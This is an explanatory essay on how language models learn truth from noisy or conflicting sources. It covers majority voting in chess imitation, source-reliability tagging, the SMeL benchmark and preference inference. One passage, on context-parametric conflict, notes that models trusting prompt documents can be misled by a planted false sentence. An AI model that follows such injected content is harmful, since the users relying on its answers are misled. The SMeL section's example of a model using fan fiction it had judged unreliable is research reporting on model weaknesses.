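Voting can work even when most answers are wrong, if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose 100 people try to name the right city out of 50. Each has a 20 per cent chance of knowing it and otherwise picks one of the other 49 at random. On average, the right city gets 20 votes and each wrong one gets fewer than two.

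Real annotators often err in the same direction. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), cites evidence that much of the apparent noise in annotated text is systematic and predictable. For example, annotators tend to mistake tweets in African American English for abuse, and models trained on their labels flag posts by Black authors disproportionately often. Adding more annotators with the same tendency would not help. Some disagreement reflects ambiguity in the sentence rather than error, and a model trained only on the majority label can become overconfident about such sentences.

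### A chess model stronger than the players it copied

A model that imitates many people can implicitly produce something like a majority vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for cases where a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data.

A perfect imitator of several chess players gives each move the average of the probabilities that the players give it. If it picks moves with those probabilities, its expected result is the average of theirs, so it can't outperform the best player on average.

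The solution is to change how the model picks its moves. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a good move a probability of 40 per cent and three different blunders 20 per cent each. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move 40 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature favours the good move because it is more probable than any single blunder, so the model plays it 84 per cent of the time at 0.25 and practically always near zero.

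Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is enough when a single expert usually gives the best answer but sometimes answers at random, and when several experts are each perfect in their own area and guess everywhere else. Suppose one player always finds the best move in endgames and another picks at random from ten moves. Averaged over the two players, the best move gets a probability of 55 per cent and each of the others gets 5 per cent, so a model with a low temperature plays endgames like the first player.

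The test of the theory used games from the website Lichess and transformers with 50 million weights. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data listed the moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of around 1500, but the 1500 model did not surpass the players whose games it trained on.

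Lowering the 1000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. This uneven gain fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 may not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. In positions common enough to measure, players in the 1500 data chose moves more similar to one another's. Three datasets provide only weak evidence, but this pattern is what one would expect if stronger players share their remaining weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues also do not claim that a low temperature produces moves or ideas that no player in the data could have found.

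### When a model can surpass its sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, list three ways for a model to do better than its sources, each with a condition on the training data:

- **Skill denoising** removes errors by majority vote. The sources' errors must be independent.
- **Skill selection** takes each answer from the people who know the subject. Those people must write about it more often than the people who don't.
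- **Skill generalisation** combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could. The facts must share a structure that the model can learn.

They tested all three with invented facts about fictional people and places. For skill denoising, each simulated expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

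Skill selection matters when many people share a misconception. Suppose ten people believe a legal myth and one lawyer knows the truth. If each writes about it once, ten of the eleven statements repeat the myth. If the lawyer instead writes about it 20 times, 20 of the 30 statements are true. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. However, the experiment seems to have drawn each expert's false beliefs separately, so it doesn't show how well selection works against a myth that everyone else repeats.

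Only skill generalisation takes the model beyond its training distribution, because the other two assume that every test question also appears in the training data. It was also by far the hardest. Abreu and colleagues tested a Llama model with 1 billion weights on questions that combined two facts known to different experts. It answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised this to 37 per cent, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60 per cent.

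### Two contradictory answers to every problem

Krestnikov used 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution, so a preference for the correct solutions could not come from their being more common. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a strong preference when the errors were random. A revised version finds that most of this preference came from the way researchers usually measure it.

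The usual pairwise test compares the probability the model gives to the correct solution with the probability it gives to one wrong solution. Suppose a random error can take 12 forms in a given problem. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one about 4 per cent. It then passes every such test without any preference for correct answers, because the wrong solutions split their half of the probability.

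Krestnikov therefore replaced the test with

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution).

A model that only copies the frequencies in its data scores exactly 50 per cent, however many forms the errors take. When the errors were random, a transformer with 86 million weights scored 59.0 per cent, and a similar model trained on a second set of problems scored 59.4 per cent. The pairwise test had ranked the correct solution higher in 87.4 per cent of comparisons, which overstates the margin above chance about fourfold.

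Models with 3.5 to 26 million weights scored below 50 per cent on the main problems, but they did not necessarily give the errors more probability than the correct solutions, because small models also give some probability to solutions that never occurred in training. A model of the smallest size, trained on related problems without errors, put only 64.1 per cent of its probability on the correct solutions by the same measure.

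When one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a type of problem, the models showed no preference at any size. Their scores ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, and most of the shortfall came from the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. If the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the training solutions instead of half, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs. At 80 per cent, it did so in 90 per cent of pairs. (The pairwise test is fair here, because one rule produces only one wrong solution.)

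The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next token. A model with 86 million weights solved 52.8 per cent of new problems when trained on random errors, and one of the same size solved 35.5 per cent when trained on a consistent false rule. Part of this gap is another effect of voting, because the correct answer can be more probable than any single random error even if the errors together have half of the probability.

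One exception is a consistent rule that added the same fixed amount to the first product in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. The model with 86 million weights assigned 55.6 per cent of the probability to the correct solutions, and smaller models also preferred them. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear which properties of a false rule stop models from preferring the correct one.

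### The withdrawn compression explanation

*Truth as a Compression Artifact* takes its title from its original explanation. Random errors take a lot of space to store because the model must memorise each one, while a single false rule takes about as little space as the true one. On this view, models favour correct answers when the truth takes less space to store, much as networks favour simple rules in general.

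If compression explained the advantage of correct solutions, a false rule that takes more space to store should lose more of the probability. Krestnikov tested this by varying the number of constants that a false rule had to store from 1 to 64. On the corrected measure, the correct solutions' share of the probability did not rise with the number of constants. It was 55.6 per cent with one constant and 51.3 per cent with 64. The first version of the paper took its main evidence from another experiment, in which using two false rules instead of one raised pairwise accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent. On the corrected measure, the correct solutions' share in that experiment stayed at 48 per cent. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

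It does seem to matter whether the model can predict which error will occur. In a further experiment, models with up to 3.08 billion weights were trained on wrong solutions chosen in different ways, then tested on new problems.

| How the wrong solution was chosen | Probability on the correct solution, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
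| By the last digit of one number in the problem, which set the size of the error | 43.1–44.7% |

The last row does not show that the models preferred the false answers. The model with 474 million weights still gave the correct solution 65.1 per cent of the probability when it was compared only with the error that the digit picked out. The score fell below 50 per cent because the model also gave some probability to other errors, and its arithmetic predictions may have been less certain. The models were also small and trained only on mathematics, but the results give no support to the hope that training on contradictory text will by itself filter out a well-organised falsehood.

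### Learning which source to believe

A consistent error that the problems alone can't expose may be easy to spot if the learner knows where each statement came from. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn this from source tags. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and used two meaningless strings as tags for two sources. Training had two stages:

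1. The model trained on tagged statements, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with the first source's statements and always contradicted the second source's.
2. The same model trained on new tagged statements about new aliases, this time without any questions or answers.

The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. A model with 2.8 billion weights answered better when the alias had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but statistically significant. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the two sources differently, but the first stage had changed how much it learned from each.

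Among models of the same family, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and grew with size. The growth may reflect general knowledge more than an ability to judge sources, since a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that an answer contradicts a statement about him. The effect also appeared in three other language models and in an image network, and weakly in a small transformer trained from scratch.

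A model follows a tag more closely when the tag has been more informative, so a trusted source's mistakes can do more harm than a distrusted source's. When both sources were right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the tag predicted reliability 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed the good source's occasional false statements more than the bad source's occasional true ones, even though its training data contained answers that showed which statements were true.

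When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on statements with a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on those with the reliable tag. This result remains unexplained. The simplest account, that the model learned to trust the reliable tag in the first stage, predicts the opposite. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

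Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered how training could have this effect. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction. After the first stage, the push from a reliable source's statement was closer in direction to the push from the matching questions and answers, so learning the statement also helped with the questions. Averaging the pushes over larger batches weakened the effect, which supports this account, but it also made the model worse at everything else. Another possibility is that the model stores statements from the two sources in different places and learns to use only one of them.

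In pretraining, models usually see documents in random order with no record of their origin, so they have to recognise sources mainly by style. Some researchers have added a web address or an identifier to each training document. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) regard this as a promising way to teach models to judge sources, but note that the models trained this way so far are small prototypes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a related experiment in which adding a fixed string to the useful documents in the training data made a model better at answering questions about them. A tag can also separate good behaviour from bad, as inoculation prompting does by tying a trait to an instruction, but the tag or instruction may later bring the trait back.

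### Judging sources in the prompt

Once a model is in use, its prompt often contains contradictions. Liu and Roth report that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google bring up conflicting evidence. A model that searches the web must therefore select which documents to rely on.

The SMeL test (Synthetic Media Literacy) measures this with invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that the tested model can't rely on facts from its training data. Another model writes about them in styles ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. Each document comes with a web address or a note that its source is unknown, and the tested model is instructed to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of error rates across sources.

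| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when only an untrustworthy document has the answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose the right answer when a reliable and an unreliable document disagree | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Write a summary without using the unreliable document | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

The models were much better at choosing between two documents than at ignoring one. They could also identify the more trustworthy sources when asked, so when they failed, it was mostly because they didn't act on that judgement. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

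The highest error rates for summaries are less serious than they seem, because they come from Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman class as potentially trustworthy. Without Reddit, error rates range from 5 to 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41 to 56 per cent for o3. Larger models did not clearly do better than smaller ones in the same family, but models that reasoned in writing usually did better than those that did not.

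These models are now more than a year old. A newer study, *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), examines a related weakness, the failure to mention that sources disagree. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting documents on 100 controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. About half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by at least one document and contradicted by at least one other. Asking for a balanced answer changed this figure by no more than two percentage points. All three models are small by late-2026 standards, and it is unknown how the strongest models would do.

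### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A document can also contradict the model's training. Whether the model should change its answer depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure of an answer and divides the other 5 per cent equally among ten alternatives, one of which a document gives as the answer. If such documents are right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise give any wrong answer with equal probability, then by Bayes' rule the model's original answer is still almost five times as likely as the document's. If they are right 99 per cent of the time, the document's answer is about five times as likely as the original.

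Experiments have seemed to disagree about how often models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which models ignored the document about 47 per cent of the time, and a 2024 study in which they followed it about 96 per cent of the time. The earlier study swapped one name in a real passage, so the rest of the passage still pointed to the original answer. The later one used passages written from scratch to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference but did not test this explanation directly.

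The paper's own experiments compare three situations: the model sees only a false statement and a question, it answers the question before seeing the false statement, or its instructions specify which source to use. The 450 questions were mostly about films, books and similar works, and the number of visits to the relevant Wikipedia page served as a measure of how well known each fact was. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement.

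| Model | Statement alone, well-known facts | After answering first, well-known facts | After answering first, obscure facts | Told to use its own knowledge, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 95.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 94.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 84.6% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 64.4% | 70.8% |

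The instruction made the largest difference for most models. When told to use only the document, all five followed the false statement every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely followed it, but DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick still often did.

How the model's own answer appears in the conversation also matters. GPT-5.5 followed 84.0 per cent of the false statements when it had given its answer in an earlier turn, but 98.2 per cent when the user reported the model's answer in the same message. Following fewer false statements after answering doesn't necessarily mean that a model weighs the evidence better, since the evidence is the same in both cases.

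Often following the document is not always a fault. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so in many cases the answer they gave up was wrong anyway. Most people who attach a document to a question probably want an answer based on it. But a model that trusts documents almost completely by default, even about well-known facts, can be misled by anyone able to place a false sentence in its prompt. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified documents against their own knowledge, though nobody has shown that this would stop a deliberate attack.

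### A person's goals and a person's mistakes

Consistent errors are a bigger problem than random ones for a learner inferring what people are trying to do. Suppose a chess player leaves the queen undefended. The player may want to win and have made a mistake, or may want to lose and be playing well. If mistakes were random, many games would settle the question, since someone who wants to win would make good moves more often than bad ones. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and a learner may be unable to tell a mistake made every time from a preference.

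Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the goals as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. A planner p turns goals into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills and biases. The behaviour π is then

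π = p(R).

Even if the learner knows π, what the person would do in every situation, the person's goals R remain open, because for any behaviour and any goals there is a planner that connects the two. The planner could, for example, ignore the goals and always produce π. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that if the true goals could be anything, then whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, there are goals for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

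The usual remedy when many explanations fit is to choose the simplest. The main result is that this doesn't help here, because three absurd explanations are always about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person has no goals, and the planner simply produces the behaviour.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they pursue it perfectly.
- The person's only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they always choose the worst possible action for it.

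Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. In any explanation that fits, running the planner (p) on the goals (R) produces the behaviour (π), so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. A short program can also build each of the absurd explanations from the behaviour, so the complexity of each is at most K(π) plus another small constant. Therefore, no explanation that fits can be simpler than the absurd ones by more than the sum of the two constants. The constants depend on the programming language, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that they are small in any reasonable one.

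Reversing both parts of an explanation causes a similar problem. If a planner p and goals R explain the behaviour, so do the opposite goals, −R, combined with a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever goals it is given. Describing this reversal takes only a few extra bits. A player who wants to win but has certain weaknesses is therefore almost equally simple to describe as one who wants to lose and fails in exactly matching ways.

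Even if the absurd explanations are almost as simple as the true one, a strict preference for simplicity might still choose the true one. The absurd explanations need a description of the person's behaviour, and the shortest description might itself rely on the person's real goals and biases. The true explanation would then be slightly shorter than the absurd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the true explanation is more complex, because it also contains information about which habits are biases. But an explanation can contain more information than the facts it explains without taking more space to write down, so this part of their case is much weaker than the rest.

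Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but they could equally say the universe began empty and its only law is a complete list of everything that happens. Nobody gives up looking for simple laws because of this. If the argument fails for physics, it might also fail for people.

The comparison is less reassuring than it seems. An observer who only wants to predict a person's behaviour can use any explanation that fits, however absurd, but an AI meant to help the person needs to know their actual goals, which the absurd explanations get wrong. There may also be a great many explanations of nearly the same length, in which case the shortest would be right only by coincidence. And a human brain may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a reward function, so that the line between goals and mistakes is partly a matter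 of judgement.

The theorem therefore removes the main reason for expecting simplicity to succeed, though it doesn't prove that simplicity must fail. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and so must already share such assumptions. The chess player could say "I was trying to win", but speaking is behaviour too, so this would settle the matter only for a listener who assumes that people usually mean what they say.
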